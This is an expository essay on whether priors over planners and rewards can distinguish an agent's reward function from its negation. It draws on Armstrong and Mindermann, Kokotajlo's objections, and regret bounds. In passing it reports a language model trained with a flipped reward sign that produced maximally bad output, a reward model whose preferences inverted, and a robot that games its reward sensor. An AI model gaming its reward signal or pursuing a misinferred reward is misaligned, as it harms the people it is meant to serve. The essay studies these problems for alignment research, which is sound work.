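# Telling a reward function from its negation: which priors over agents can do it

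## Rewards, planners and the two explanations of one behaviour

Inverse reinforcement learning means inferring the goals of an agent, such as a person, an animal or a computer program, from its behaviour. In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000), Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell formalised the problem as extracting a reward function from observed, optimal behaviour. They had in mind teaching machines skills by example and finding out what natural systems optimise. Economists do something similar, called revealed preference, when they infer what people want from what they choose.

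No amount of observed behaviour can distinguish an agent that maximises a reward function R from one that minimises its negative, −R, because the two act identically. The same agent can be described as pursuing R with complete success or as pursuing −R and failing as badly as possible. An observer needs something besides behaviour to prefer one description. That may be a prior, meaning a weighting of hypotheses fixed before observing the agent, or other evidence, such as information about the agent's inner workings.

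### Policies, reward functions and planners

Researchers usually model the agent's world as a Markov decision process: a set of states, a set of actions, and a rule giving the probability of each next state after each action. A policy, written π, fixes what the agent does in every state. A reward function, R, assigns a number to each action in each state. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, score a policy by its expected return, which is the sum of the rewards the agent can expect to collect by following it, with later rewards counting for less. A policy's regret is the return of the best available policy minus its own return, both measured by the same R.

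Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, use a planner, p, to connect what an agent wants with what it does. The planner is a function that takes in a reward function, R, and returns a policy, π, so that p(R) = π. It includes all the agent's skill, blunders and biases. A chess beginner and a grandmaster may share a reward function (winning) and differ only in their planners. A planner-reward pair (p, R) is one complete explanation of a policy, and it is compatible with the policy π if p(R) = π.

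Most methods of inverse reinforcement learning assume a planner instead of inferring one. Skalse and Abate say these methods usually assume that the agent acts optimally, or nearly so with some noise, and they doubt that any such simple model fits real people. Armstrong and Mindermann leave the planner open because human errors are systematic. People are inconsistent over time, overweight losses and forget things. But when the planner is left open, the negated reward function becomes a possible explanation of their behaviour.

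### Ten choices between two doors

Suppose an agent chooses between two doors, A and B, ten times and takes A every time. Let the reward function R assign +1 to A and −1 to B. The agent's total is +10, the highest possible, so "it maximises R" explains all ten choices. Under −R, which assigns −1 to A and +1 to B, the same choices total −10, the lowest possible, so "it minimises −R" explains them equally well. Both explanations also predict that the agent would take A on an eleventh choice.

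An agent that maximises −R takes B, and so does an agent that minimises R, so observing a single A refutes both hypotheses. The data cannot rule out negating both the reward function and the planner. Armstrong and Mindermann define the negated planner −p by −p(R) = p(−R), so for any planner, biased or not, −p applied to −R gives the same policy as p applied to R.

Behaviour alone cannot rule out a minimiser, however perverse one sounds. In the comments under Armstrong's *Humans can be assigned any values whatsoever…*, an informal post on the same result, one reader described picking up a kitchen knife that morning and making a sandwich, when another possible action was a stab in the gut. The reader argued that a reward function that ranks the stab higher is surely wrong. It surely is, but the sandwich does not show this, because an agent that minimises that reward function would also make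 the sandwich. The reader has added a belief that people do not want to be stabbed, or that they mostly do what they want. This is a normative assumption, one about wants or rationality that observation alone cannot supply. Armstrong replied that rejecting any specific reward function takes at most one bit of information, and that the hard part is the multitude of others. Settling the sign alone therefore takes only one more bit, but it is difficult to say where that bit could come from.

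### What observation can change

Bayes' rule makes the gap exact. Yudkowsky, So8res and Church (2016), in *Probability notation for Bayes' rule*, write it in odds form for two hypotheses, H₁ and H₂, and a piece of evidence e:

P(H₁)/P(H₂) × P(e | H₁)/P(e | H₂) = P(H₁ | e)/P(H₂ | e)

The posterior odds equal the prior odds times the likelihood ratio, where the likelihood of a hypothesis is the probability of the observed choices if that hypothesis is true. Let H₁ be "the agent maximises R" and H₂ be "the agent minimises −R". Under either hypothesis, the agent chooses A with probability 1, so the likelihood ratio is 1 however many times the observer sees it choose A. An observer who starts at odds of 8 to 1 will still be at 8 to 1 after ten choices, or after a thousand more.

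The ten choices are evidence against random choice. An agent that picks a door at random has a 1/1,024 chance of choosing A all ten times, while one that maximises R is certain to. The run therefore raises the odds of the maximiser over the random agent by a factor of 1,024. It raises the odds of the minimiser of −R over the random agent by the same factor, so the odds between maximiser and minimiser don't change. Armstrong and Mindermann start from the extreme case of an observer who knows the agent's entire policy, can already predict every action, and so learns nothing by watching one.

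### Prior odds from the length of programs

If the likelihoods are equal, the posterior odds equal the prior odds, and Occam's razor is a natural source for those. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) gives the common reading of the razor as "keep the simplest theory consistent with the observations". In its example, a man called Fred walks past houses numbered 1, 2 and 3 and expects the next to be 4. The builder might have followed the prime numbers instead, which would make it 5. Both rules fit the numbers Fred has seen, and he prefers the simpler one.

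Applying Occam's razor in a calculation requires a measure of simplicity. The Kolmogorov complexity of an object, K, is the length in bits of the shortest program that outputs it. A string of a thousand A's has low complexity because a short program can print "A" a thousand times. A record of a thousand coin tosses almost certainly has a complexity of about a thousand bits or more, because it has no pattern and the program has to contain the whole record. The length of a program also depends on the programming language it is written in, which is called the reference machine.

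A program-length prior gives a hypothesis of complexity K a weight proportional to 2^(−K), so each additional bit halves the weight. If the shortest program for one hypothesis takes 20 bits and the shortest for its rival takes 23, the prior odds are 2³, or 8 to 1. *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* points out that any function that falls as K rises would respect Occam's razor. Powers of two arise naturally if fair coin flips supply a computer's program, because a particular program of length ℓ then turns up with probability 2^(−ℓ). Ray Solomonoff's universal prior adds up these probabilities over all the programs that produce a given output. The shortest program alone contributes 2^(−K), so the sum is at least that large.

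Fred only has to rely on simplicity until he reaches the fourth house, where the number will favour one rule over the other. The observer at the doors will never get such evidence, because nothing the agent does there can change the odds between R and −R, so whatever odds the prior sets are final.

### Harmless and harmful changes of a reward function

Reward functions are never unique, and much of the ambiguity is innocent. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, prove that for any constant c and any positive number α, an agent with reward function αR + c has the same optimal policies as an agent with R, in every environment. The constant is background reward that the agent receives whatever it does. The multiplier is a choice of units, like dollars or cents. They also give a standard form that removes both: subtract the lowest value,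 then divide by the range. Applied to the doors, with α = 3 and c = 5 as samples, this gives:

| Reward function | Pays for A, B | Ten A's | Ten B's | Standard form for A, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R | +1, −1 | +10 | −10 | 1, 0 |
| R + 5 | +6, +4 | +60 | +40 | 1, 0 |
| 3R | +3, −3 | +30 | −30 | 1, 0 |
| −R | −1, +1 | −10 | +10 | 0, 1 |

Adding 5 or multiplying by 3 changes the totals but not their order. Multiplying by −1 reverses the order, so the theorem requires α to be positive.

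Skalse and Abate give the complete list of changes to a reward function that preserve the ranking of all policies in a given environment: positive scaling, potential shaping and redistribution. Potential shaping adds reward for entering a state and subtracts it for leaving. Redistribution shifts reward among an action's possible outcomes without changing the average. Negating the reward function changes the ranking unless every policy scores the same.

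Skalse and Abate note that εR and −εR can be arbitrarily close together and still rank policies in opposite orders. For example, a reward of +0.001 for door A and −0.001 for door B is almost the same as its negation, but an agent maximising the first would choose A and an agent maximising the second would choose B. *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2020) defines a distance that takes account of this. To compute it, one removes any potential shaping, finds the correlation ρ between the two reward functions, and takes the square root of (1 − ρ)/2. The distance between R and 3R + 5 is 0 because their correlation is 1, while the distance between R and −R is 1, the largest possible, because their correlation is −1.

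Amin and Singh show that an observer who can choose the environments, for example by changing the doors, needs only a small number of them to recover an agent's reward function up to harmless changes. Their proof assumes that the agent is optimal. Armstrong and Mindermann reply that more environments need not help once the agent's rationality is in question, because an agent that minimises −R behaves the same as one that maximises R in every environment.

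### Why the sign matters

An observer who only wants to predict or copy the agent can ignore the sign, since the agent chooses door A under both explanations. Skalse and Abate point out more generally that imitation can succeed even if the inferred preferences are wrong. The danger comes when a helper pursues the inferred reward function with its own skill. Much of the reason for inferring rewards is to build such a helper, because one that only copied people could never do better than they do.

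Suppose the agent's true reward function is R. A helper that has settled on R picks A ten times and scores +10, while a helper that has settled on −R picks B ten times and scores −10 under R. The second helper's regret is 20, the maximum in this example. A more competent helper would do no better, because picking B every time is the correct way to maximise −R.

A helper can hedge by picking each door five times, which scores 0 and has a regret of 10 whichever sign is correct. No policy has a better worst case, because for any policy the regret under R and the regret under −R add up to the spread between the best and worst returns. That spread is 20 here, so the larger regret is at least 10. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a theorem by Tom Everitt and colleagues that gives the same bound for a helper that knows nothing about the reward function. Whatever policy the helper follows, some reward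 function makes its regret at least half the maximum.

Flipped signs also occur in practice. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) describes an experiment in which researchers trained a language model to write text that people would judge positive and happy. A code change accidentally reversed the sign of the reward. That alone would usually have produced incoherent text, but the bug also reversed the sign of a penalty term, so training still kept the model close to natural language. The researchers had told human raters to give sexually explicit text very low ratings, and the model soon wrote nothing else, however innocuous the prompt. The paper calls this result "not gibberish but maximally bad output". The researchers were asleep during training and noticed the problem only after it had finished.

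A more recent case involves a reward model, a network that scores text so that developers can train other models on the scores. *Compression Precedes, Content Decides* (2026) reports that fine-tuning one on 1,000 harmful preference pairs from a single domain inverted its preferences in seven other domains.

Neither case depends on the negation symmetry, and in both the researchers could recognise the reversal because they already knew which texts were good. An observer who has only the agent's behaviour lacks that independent standard, so the prior must supply one unless further evidence does. The question for each prior is therefore what, if anything, makes it favour R over −R.

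## A program-length prior over planners and rewards

An observer can apply a program-length prior to whole explanations by counting the bits needed to write down a planner and a reward function together. In the NeurIPS 2018 version of their paper, Armstrong and Mindermann prove in a few lines that such a prior can favour a reward function over its negative, or the reverse, by at most a fixed number of bits. They also argue that the prior will tend to favour explanations that misdescribe the agent in other ways. This second claim depends on how complicated human motives are, and the AI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo disputes their argument for it.

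### Any reward function fits any policy

The proofs assume finitely many states and actions, a fixed starting state, and deterministic policies. A reward function can assign any values between −1 and +1, so the negative of every candidate is also a candidate. A planner can be any function from reward functions to policies, including one that chooses bad policies. In the door example, the ten rounds are the states. There are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 policies, and a reward function is a list of twenty numbers, one for each door in each round.

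*Impossibility of deducing preferences and rationality from human policy* (2017), an earlier version of the paper, proves the basic theorem that for every policy π and every reward function R, some planner p satisfies p(R) = π. The proof needs only a planner that returns π for every reward function. An agent that chooses A ten times may therefore want A, want B, or want B only in even-numbered rounds. The policy rules out only planners that don't produce π from any reward function. The observer learns only which pairs of planner and reward function produce π.

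R and −R are equally likely at this stage if every planner and both reward functions get equal weight. Suppose R and −R are the only reward functions. A planner assigns one of 1,024 policies to each, so there are 1,024 × 1,024 = 1,048,576 planners. Exactly 1,024 of them turn R into ten A's, because their policy for −R can be anything, and for the same reason exactly 1,024 turn −R into ten A's.

No-free-lunch theorems like this one usually matter little once the observer prefers simple hypotheses. Armstrong and Mindermann explain that real data come from structured processes of limited complexity, so the possibilities are not equally likely. One might hope that most of the planners in the count are long, arbitrary lists, and that a program-length prior would eliminate them and leave the sensible one.

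### Three short and unhelpful explanations

Running the planner in a compatible pair on its reward function produces π, so the shortest program for the pair can be at most a few bits shorter than the shortest program for π. Armstrong and Mindermann describe three pairs that come close to this lower bound.

In the indifferent pair, the planner ignores its input and returns π, and the reward function is zero everywhere. In the greedy pair, the planner picks the action with the highest immediate reward in each state, and the reward function, R_π, is 1 for whatever π does there and 0 for anything else. Negating both parts of the greedy pair gives the anti-greedy pair, whose planner picks the action with the lowest immediate reward and whose reward function is -1 for whatever π does and 0 for anything else. Each pair takes a line or two of code beyond the program for π, to return 0, find a maximum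 or minimum, or check whether two actions match.

| Pair | Reward for A, B | How the planner chooses | What a helper given this reward function does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximiser with R | +1, −1 | Highest total | Takes A |
| Minimiser with −R | −1, +1 | Lowest total | Takes B |
| Indifferent | 0, 0 | Always A, whatever the reward | Has no reason to prefer either door |
| Greedy | 1, 0 | Highest immediate reward | Takes A |
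| Anti-greedy | −1, 0 | Lowest immediate reward | Takes B |

The greedy pair does no harm in the door example. Its reward function is R in standard form, because this agent never errs and never has to plan ahead. But suppose the agent wants A throughout and takes B by mistake in the seventh round. The greedy reward function then assigns reward to B in that round, and a helper that relies on it will repeat the mistake, which lowers the total reward under R by 2. If we model a person with the greedy pair, every relapse and every misread signpost counts as something the person wanted. The indifferent pair leaves a helper with no wishes to serve, because it models everything the person does as a reflex.

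### Six operations and a bound on the sign

To make "a line or two of code" precise, Armstrong and Mindermann list six basic operations that any sensible programming language should express briefly:

1. attach the zero reward function to a planner;
2. attach the greedy planner to a reward function;
3. run a planner on a reward function to get a policy;
4. negate both members of a pair;
5. turn a policy into the planner that always returns it;
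6. turn a policy into the reward function that pays for following it.

These operations can be combined to convert any compatible pair (p, R) into a degenerate one. Running p on R recovers π. The indifferent pair combines the zero reward with a planner that ignores its input and always returns π. The greedy pair combines the greedy planner with R_π, the reward built from π. Applying double negation to the greedy pair gives the anti-greedy pair.

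A language is *c-reasonable* if none of these conversions, and no double negation of a pair, raises the pair's Kolmogorov complexity by more than c bits. Every language for which such a limit exists is c-reasonable for some c, so the name fits only when c is small. The authors leave it to intuition how small c has to be.

Their Proposition 7 follows from converting the shortest pair compatible with π. Each of the degenerate pairs is at most c bits longer than that pair, so a program-length prior gives each of them at least 2^(−c) times the weight of the shortest pair.

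Proposition 8 concerns the sign. If (p, R) is compatible with π and the language is c-reasonable, then

|K(−p, −R) − K(p, R)| ≤ c.

For the proof, recall that the negated pair (−p, −R) yields the same policy as (p, R), so it is also compatible with π. By the definition of c-reasonable, negating (p, R) adds at most c bits, so K(−p, −R) ≤ K(p, R) + c. Negating again restores the original pair, so K(p, R) ≤ K(−p, −R) + c.

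The prior can favour either pair over the other by a factor of at most 2^c. If c were 3, the odds between "maximises R" and "minimises −R" could not exceed 8 to 1. The number of bits needed to encode a minus sign depends on the reference machine. An observer who wants to know only the reward function must add up the weights of all the planners that produce π from R. The same bound applies to the totals for R and −R, because negation matches each of those planners with exactly one that produces π from −R, and the two planners' weights differ by a factor of at most 2^c.

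The bound is the same however complicated the agent is. A chess grandmaster's policy might take millions of bits to write down, and any pair that explains it would take about as many, but the lengths of the pair and its negation would still differ by at most c bits. The proposition also doesn't determine which pair is shorter, so the shorter one could contain −R.

### Whether the intended pair is longer

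Call the pair that people would accept as a fair account of an agent's wishes and abilities the intended pair. Proposition 7 places the degenerate pairs close to the shortest compatible pair, but the intended pair might itself be the shortest. Armstrong and Mindermann need a separate argument that it is not, and they build one from a function that measures how far each action falls short:

B(s) = R(s, π(s)) − max over a of R(s, a).

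B is the reward for what the agent does in state s minus the highest reward it could have collected there. B is 0 in every state for the greedy and indifferent pairs and −1 in every state for the anti-greedy pair, so all three lists of B values take almost no space. B is also 0 throughout for the maximiser at the doors, but if the agent slips in round seven, B is −2 in that round.

For a person, the list would be long and irregular. It would record each bias and oversight, and each time the person gave up something now for something later. In Armstrong's example, people offer more for an item after seeing a large but irrelevant number, and they also offer more for better-tasting chocolate. Only the first effect, called anchoring, is a bias. The intended pair has to contain that distinction, and none of the degenerate pairs does. If such distinctions cannot be inferred from the behaviour,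 specifying them takes extra bits.

The 2017 version turns this into a theorem. Let C be a number of bits large enough to cover any one of the elementary steps. Building the anti-greedy pair from π takes four such steps, and the other two degenerate pairs take no more, so all three are at most 4C bits longer than π. Recovering both π and B from the intended pair takes one step, so the intended pair is at most C bits shorter than a description of π and B together. If describing π and B together takes over 5C bits more than describing π alone, the intended pair is therefore longer than all three degenerate ones. For example, suppose π takes 1,000 bits and C is 20. The degenerate pairs then take at most 1,080 bits. If π and B together take more than 1,100 bits, the intended pair takes more than 1,080.

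The theorem's conclusion depends on that proviso. A NeurIPS reviewer of Armstrong and Mindermann called it a strong assumption, thought the factor of 5 contrived, and complained that the paper put no upper limit on C. A large C makes the proviso harder to meet and weakens the claim "within a few C of the shortest". The reviewer was later convinced by the authors' explanation of why B should be complex and raised the paper's score. But that explanation is an argument about people, and nobody has measured the complexity of B for any human.

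This argument cannot separate R from −R, even if it works against the intended pair. In every state, the shortfall under R and the shortfall under −R add up to the gap between the best and worst available rewards. At the doors, that gap is 2. When the agent takes A, it falls short by 0 under R and by 2 under −R. When it takes B by mistake, it falls short by 2 under R and by 0 under −R. Given R and one list of shortfalls, we can compute the other by subtraction. The minimiser's list is therefore about as complex as the maximiser's, so this argument for the complexity of (p, R) applies equally well to (−p, −R).

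### Charging for running time

The greedy pair is short but inefficient. To find the action with the highest reward, its planner has to evaluate R_π for every action, and R_π runs π again each time. Choosing between two doors therefore takes twice as much work as running π once, and choosing among a hundred takes a hundred times as much. A prior that penalized running time as well as length might make such explanations improbable.

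Kokotajlo had a different reason for wanting the prior to penalise running time. A very short program might generate a particular person's behaviour by simulating an entire universe with simple laws, waiting until some civilisation in it writes out that person's policy, and copying the text. This program would be very slow, and he thought a prior for the workings of a finite mind ought to penalise it.

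In an appendix, Armstrong and Mindermann consider two measures that penalize running time. Kt adds the logarithm of the running time to the length of the programs, and KT adds the running time itself. With logarithms to base 2, the greedy pair's repeated runs add 1 bit to Kt with two doors and just under 7 bits with a hundred. They can add far more to KT. If π takes 1,000 steps, running it a hundred times instead of once adds 99,000.

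Neither penalty rules out the indifferent pair, which runs π once and never calls its reward function. For the greedy and anti-greedy pairs, the authors also have to assume that a planner receives the reward function's source code and not just the values it returns. A modified greedy planner can then inspect the code first. If the code has the form "run this policy and return 1 if the action matches", the planner extracts the policy, runs it once and returns the result. On any other code it searches through the actions as before. It gives the same output as the original greedy planner on every input, so it counts as the same planner. It is fast on this one input because it can read the policy from the code, which a planner given only reward values could not do.

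Armstrong referred Kokotajlo to this appendix. Kokotajlo replied that the intended pair might still have the lowest complexity once the measure includes running time. The appendix does not rule this out, since it shows only that degenerate pairs still have low complexity.

Penalizing running time does little to distinguish R from −R. An agent that looks for the highest value of R makes as many comparisons as one that looks for the lowest value of −R. Even a program that flipped the sign at every look-up would slow down by no more than a constant factor, which adds at most a fixed number of bits under Kt. Under KT, each flip would add a step, and these could add up over a long calculation. A programmer can usually avoid the extra steps by writing the negated rewards and the search for a minimum directly into the code.

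The appendix also shows why some simpler fixes fail. Limiting only the reward function's complexity still allows the indifferent pair, because no reward function is simpler than zero. Limiting only the planner's complexity still allows the greedy pair. Requiring the two to be of similar complexity excludes all three degenerate pairs but allows mixtures of them, such as an agent that takes A by reflex in rounds one to five and for a reward in rounds six to ten. A rule based only on the complexity of the two parts will hardly ever separate a pair from its negation, since negation leaves both complexities almost unchanged.

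### What an undecided sign costs a helper

Picking each door five times was the best hedge for a helper because the regrets of any policy under R and −R add up to a fixed total. A short calculation shows why, and it also covers a helper that acts in a new environment, with the same states and actions but different consequences. Write V_R(π) for the return of policy π under R, and V*_R for the highest return any policy can achieve. A policy's return under −R is −V_R(π), so its two regrets add up to

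[V*_R − V_R(π)] + [V*_(−R) + V_R(π)] = V*_R + V*_(−R).

The helper's policy cancels out, leaving the difference between the best and worst returns under R. Armstrong and Mindermann get the half-maximum bound by applying this sum to the reward function with the widest range. Since every reward function fits every observed policy, watching the agent first does not improve the guarantee.

At the doors, a helper that takes A k times out of ten has regret 2(10 − k) under R and 2k under −R:

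| Times the helper takes A | Regret if the agent wants R | Regret if the agent wants −R | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 20 | 20 |
| 8 | 4 | 16 | 20 |
| 5 | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| 0 | 20 | 0 | 20 |

The theorem came out of a different problem. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) studies a machine whose reward signal may be faulty. Its example is a household robot that finds that standing in the shower short-circuits its sensor and produces the maximum reading. The shower reading may be false, in which case the robot should bake cakes, or the cake reading may be false and the shower really good. Rewards run from 0 to 1, and the proof pairs every reward function R with its mirror image 1 − R, together with a fault that makes the two give identical readings. Over t steps, any policy's true returns under the two add up to t. The planner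 corresponds to the fault because it stands between the true reward and what the observer sees. The NeurIPS reviewer also made this comparison, and advised putting less weight on the regret theorem and more on the result about simplicity, which was new.

*On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) gives a version that measures regret as a share of the attainable value. In its example, an agent moves between two states without knowing which one has the reward. Its best worst-case strategy is to alternate, which loses half the attainable value, just as alternating between the doors does.

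A helper that minimizes expected regret would behave differently from one that guards against the worst case. At odds of 8 to 1 in favour of R, taking A every time has an expected regret of 20/9, or about 2.2, compared with 10 for the five-five split. Expected regret is linear in k, so the best choice is always one extreme or the other unless the odds are exactly even, when every choice has an expected regret of 10. Any tilt in the prior, however small, would therefore make the helper choose door A all ten times or door B all ten times, even if the tilt is a few bits that reflect only the wording of a programming language.

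Everitt and colleagues avoid their theorem's conclusion by assuming that some states are safe, meaning that the signal there is certainly correct. In the doors example, the equivalent would be one round in which the observer knows that the agent got what it wanted. If the agent wants the same thing in every round, that one round is enough to determine the sign of its reward function. The observer would have to learn that the agent got what it wanted from something other than the agent's choices.

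### Kokotajlo's reply and the analogy with physics

Kokotajlo accepts that the degenerate pairs are almost as short as the shortest program for the behaviour, but he denies that Armstrong and Mindermann have shown the intended pair to be any longer. Every program that generates human behaviour is complicated, so what matters is how the intended pair compares with the others. His rival hypothesis is that the intended pair may be the shortest way to generate the policy π. The shortest program for π would then contain p and R. The degenerate pairs would also have to contain p and R, plus a wrapper, which would make each of them slightly longer than the intended pair.

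His other objection is that the argument proves too much. Physicists explain the history of the universe, E, by laws L applied to initial conditions C, so that L(C) = E. This also allows degenerate pairs that are barely longer than the shortest program for E. C could be an empty void and L could be "and then E happens", or C could be all of E and L could do nothing. If such pairs disqualify Occam's razor for preferences, they should also disqualify it for physics, where most people think it works.

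Armstrong's answer to the first objection compares programs with compressed files. Suppose one file unpacks into a picture, and another unpacks into the same picture plus a second, detailed one. The second file must be larger, unless the extra picture follows easily from the first. The policy is the picture the files share, and the record of the agent's biases is the extra one. So the intended pair is longer than the policy unless some simple procedure derives a person's biases from their behaviour. Kokotajlo replied that this begs the question, because if his hypothesis is true, the biases can be derived from the shortest program for the behaviour with little extra code. Armstrong granted the possibility but said that it needs support, and that the failure so far to find a simple derivation counts against it.

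The slip in round seven illustrates their disagreement. The agent chooses B in that round and A in the other nine. An observer who already knows that the agent always wants A can compute the shortfall in every round, so recording the biases adds nothing to the program's length. But an agent that wanted a change in round seven would have behaved identically. A program that classifies the B as a mistake needs code to do so, and a program for a human being would need to classify a lifetime of decisions. Kokotajlo bets that the mechanism that produces the decisions already distinguishes mistakes from changes in what the person wants. Neither he nor Armstrong can produce the program that would settle the question.

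Armstrong added that splitting behaviour into wishes and errors is very hard to write as code, and that people underestimate the difficulty because reading other minds comes naturally to them. He was not very worried about the three degenerate pairs, since two bits of information would exclude them. But near-degenerate pairs would take their place, and by the time the observer had excluded those too, they would have defined the intended pair by hand.

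Armstrong said that the comparison with physics matches the wrong tasks. Physicists want to predict what happens, including what would happen in other circumstances, which corresponds to finding an agent's policy. Dividing the policy into planner and reward is a further step. A physicist with unlimited data and computing power would have nothing left to do, but an observer who knew an agent's entire policy would still have to decide what the agent wants.

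Kokotajlo pointed out that scientists also ask what would have happened if things had been different, and that they answer by changing the initial conditions and keeping the laws. Suppose someone asks whether any missiles would have been launched if a government had posted its nuclear launch codes on the internet. If the laws are just "E happens", the answer is that posting the codes would have changed nothing, and it would be dangerous to believe that.

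One commenter agreed that the shortest pair for E probably would not support such questions, but said that if it did, it would be because the world really runs on laws that stay the same whatever the starting point. The same commenter would be astonished to learn that people really have a reward function in their heads that drives what they do. Another noted that a predictor can answer the launch-code question without any division if a record of the posting is added to the data so far and the predictor is asked what comes next.

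A third commenter found what seems to be the most important difference. Laws of nature turn each state of the world into the next, so a single history shows the same laws applied to a vast number of inputs. A planner turns a reward function into a policy, and a person supplies only one example of that, with the reward function hidden. Laws that merely list E have to specify every event separately, while the same short laws can account for many events. A planner can't be reused in this way, because nobody sees it applied to a second reward function.

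The physics analogy therefore weakens the claim that the prior must favour degenerate pairs, but it doesn't show that the prior favours the intended pair. Simplicity clearly helps in some cases. Kokotajlo describes someone who professes concern for the poor but gives little, gives conspicuously and gives to ineffective causes. A wish to help could explain this behaviour only with several special excuses, so a wish to seem caring is a much shorter explanation. These two reward functions are not negatives of each other, so no theorem limits how much their complexities can differ.

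### The objections that reach the sign

Even if Kokotajlo's hypothesis is true and the intended pair is the shortest of all, Proposition 8 still applies, so the pair with −R is at most c bits longer. In the donor example, "wants to seem caring and manages it" may be a hundred bits shorter than the string of excuses, but it can be at most c bits shorter than "wants to seem callous and fails every time". The dispute over the complexity of human biases, the flaming letters and the penalty for running time all concern which pair ranks highest among those with a given sign of reward.

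One of Kokotajlo's objections does bear on the symmetry. He said that if the razor cannot separate (p, R) from (−p, −R), it cannot separate any theory from a bizarre twin that inverts several of its parts so that the inversions cancel out. Armstrong replied that the razor works in other fields, which shows that this one is different. That inference is hasty, because physics has such twins too. Physicists could swap the labels of positive and negative charge throughout their theories without changing any prediction, and the razor would favor one version over the other by at most a few bits.

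The twins cause no problems in physics because physicists use the whole theory. Whichever labels they choose, the inversions cancel in every calculation, including counterfactual ones. A helper instead discards the planner and pursues the reward function with its own planner, so nothing cancels the inversion in −R.

The commenters' point about counterfactuals leads to the same conclusion. Suppose one could give the agent a new reward function that rewards B. The maximiser would switch to B and the minimiser would stay with A, which would settle the sign. But the observer would have to know that the new function rewards B rather than penalises it, which presupposes the sign for the new case. Armstrong and Mindermann describe a poker player whose decision procedure suggests what she is playing for, and they note that this reading relies on the procedure's labels meaning what they appear to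 mean.

Learning the planner from data is another way to try to avoid the problem. According to the note that introduces a repost of Armstrong's essay, machine learning could not learn the biases and the reward function together without further assumptions. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (2019) describes an attempt to learn a demonstrator's planner as a neural network instead of fixing its biases in advance. This gave better estimates of the reward than assuming the wrong bias did, but the gain was much smaller than the loss from replacing an exact planner with one that a network could learn. The paper recommends combining data with known human biases. A training procedure that scores only the fit to behaviour gives the same score to a learned pair and its negation, so the starting point or the limits on the planner have to determine the sign.

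Methods that do recover reward functions limit which planners they consider. Armstrong and Mindermann reconsider an experiment by Owain Evans and colleagues, who inferred both the preferences and the biases of simulated agents walking to restaurants. The method worked well, but the experimenters had allowed only six planners, none of which aimed for the restaurant the agent liked least. The agents were noisily rational, inconsistent over time without knowing it, or inconsistent over time and aware of it, and each type had one version that knew which restaurants were open and one that did not.

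An observer can also tell a reward function from its negation by making an assumption about how the agent learns. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) studies an observer watching an agent that is still learning to act well. The agent is a no-regret learner, meaning that its average loss compared with the best policy approaches zero over time. In general, the observer can identify only the agent's preferred action in each state, not how the agent ranks the others. Bounding the error in the whole reward function requires a stronger assumption about how often the agent makes mistakes of each size.

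With two doors, the agent's preferred action is enough to settle the sign of the reward function. If the agent tries both doors at first and ends by always taking A, the observer can conclude that it prefers A, though not by how much. This conclusion relies on the assumption that experience moves the agent towards more reward. The learning curve alone would not justify it, because an agent learning to minimise −R would try the same doors in the same order.

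## The choice of programming language and the cost of a minus sign

Proposition 8 allows a program-length prior to favour either R or −R over the other by up to c bits. A few bits might be all an observer needs. But the size and direction of the preference depend on which programming language is used as the reference machine.

### Odds that data cannot move

If the shortest program for "maximises R" is k bits shorter than the shortest program for "minimises −R", the odds are 2^k to 1 in favour of R, and they don't change no matter how often the agent chooses door A.

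In ordinary prediction, a badly chosen language does limited damage because the data correct the predictor. *Approximate Solomonoff Induction* (Li and Teng, 2026) gives the standard guarantee for a predictor that averages over all computable processes with weights proportional to 2^(−K). Its expected total squared error stays below a fixed multiple of the true process's complexity, however long the sequence runs. In a language that makes the true process 20 bits longer, the predictor may make more mistakes early on, but it recovers. In the doors example, neither explanation ever makes a wrong prediction, so the data cannot correct for a bad choice of language.

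Switching languages can greatly change the odds. Suppose each of two languages can run the other's programs with an interpreter at most d bits long. Switching between them then changes the complexity of any hypothesis by at most d bits. If one hypothesis gets longer and another shorter, the gap between them can change by up to 2d bits, which changes their odds by a factor of up to 4^d. Even ten-bit interpreters would allow a factor of about a million. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that d can be arbitrarily large. Someone could design a language in which the single digit 0 encodes the intended pair and every other pair takes an extremely long program. The prior would then pick the right reward function only because the designer already knew it.

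Less contrived languages can also give opposite odds on the sign. One might sort lists in ascending order but have no command for finding the highest or lowest item. To describe the minimiser of −R, a programmer would sort the doors by reward and take item 0, the first. The maximiser of R would need item −1, which in Python and some other languages means the last. The two reward tables, "+1, −1" and "−1, +1", contain the same characters, so the minus sign in the index makes the maximiser's program one character longer. At eight bits per character, and if no shorter programs exist, the odds are 256 to 1 that the agent minimises −R. If the language sorted in descending order, the odds would be 256 to 1 that the agent maximises R.

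Any language L has a mirror language L*, which runs each program as L would but negates both the planner and the reward function if the output is a planner-reward pair. A program that outputs (p, R) in L therefore outputs (−p, −R) in L*. If L favours R by k bits, L* favours −R by k bits. An observer who relies on L's preference needs a reason to use L instead of L*, and the agent's behaviour cannot provide one.

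### One bit decides what a helper does

As the expected-regret calculation showed, a helper at the doors acts on any tilt in the prior, however small. The same holds in every environment. If the helper gives weight q to R and 1 − q to −R, the expected return of a policy π is

q·V_R(π) − (1 − q)·V_R(π) = (2q − 1)·V_R(π).

A helper that maximises expected return therefore behaves as if it were certain that the reward function was (2q − 1)R. It maximises R if q is above one half and −R if q is below. Odds of 2^k to 1 correspond to q = 2^k/(2^k + 1), which gives these results at the doors:

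| Bits in favour of R (k) | Weight on R (q) | 2q − 1 | Helper's best policy | Total it expects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −8 | 1/257 | −255/257 | B ten times | 9.9 |
| −1 | 1/3 | −1/3 | B ten times | 3.3 |
| 0 | 1/2 | 0 | No preference | 0 |
| 1 | 2/3 | 1/3 | A ten times | 3.3 |
| 3 | 8/9 | 7/9 | A ten times | 7.8 |
| 8 | 256/257 | 255/257 | A ten times | 9.9 |

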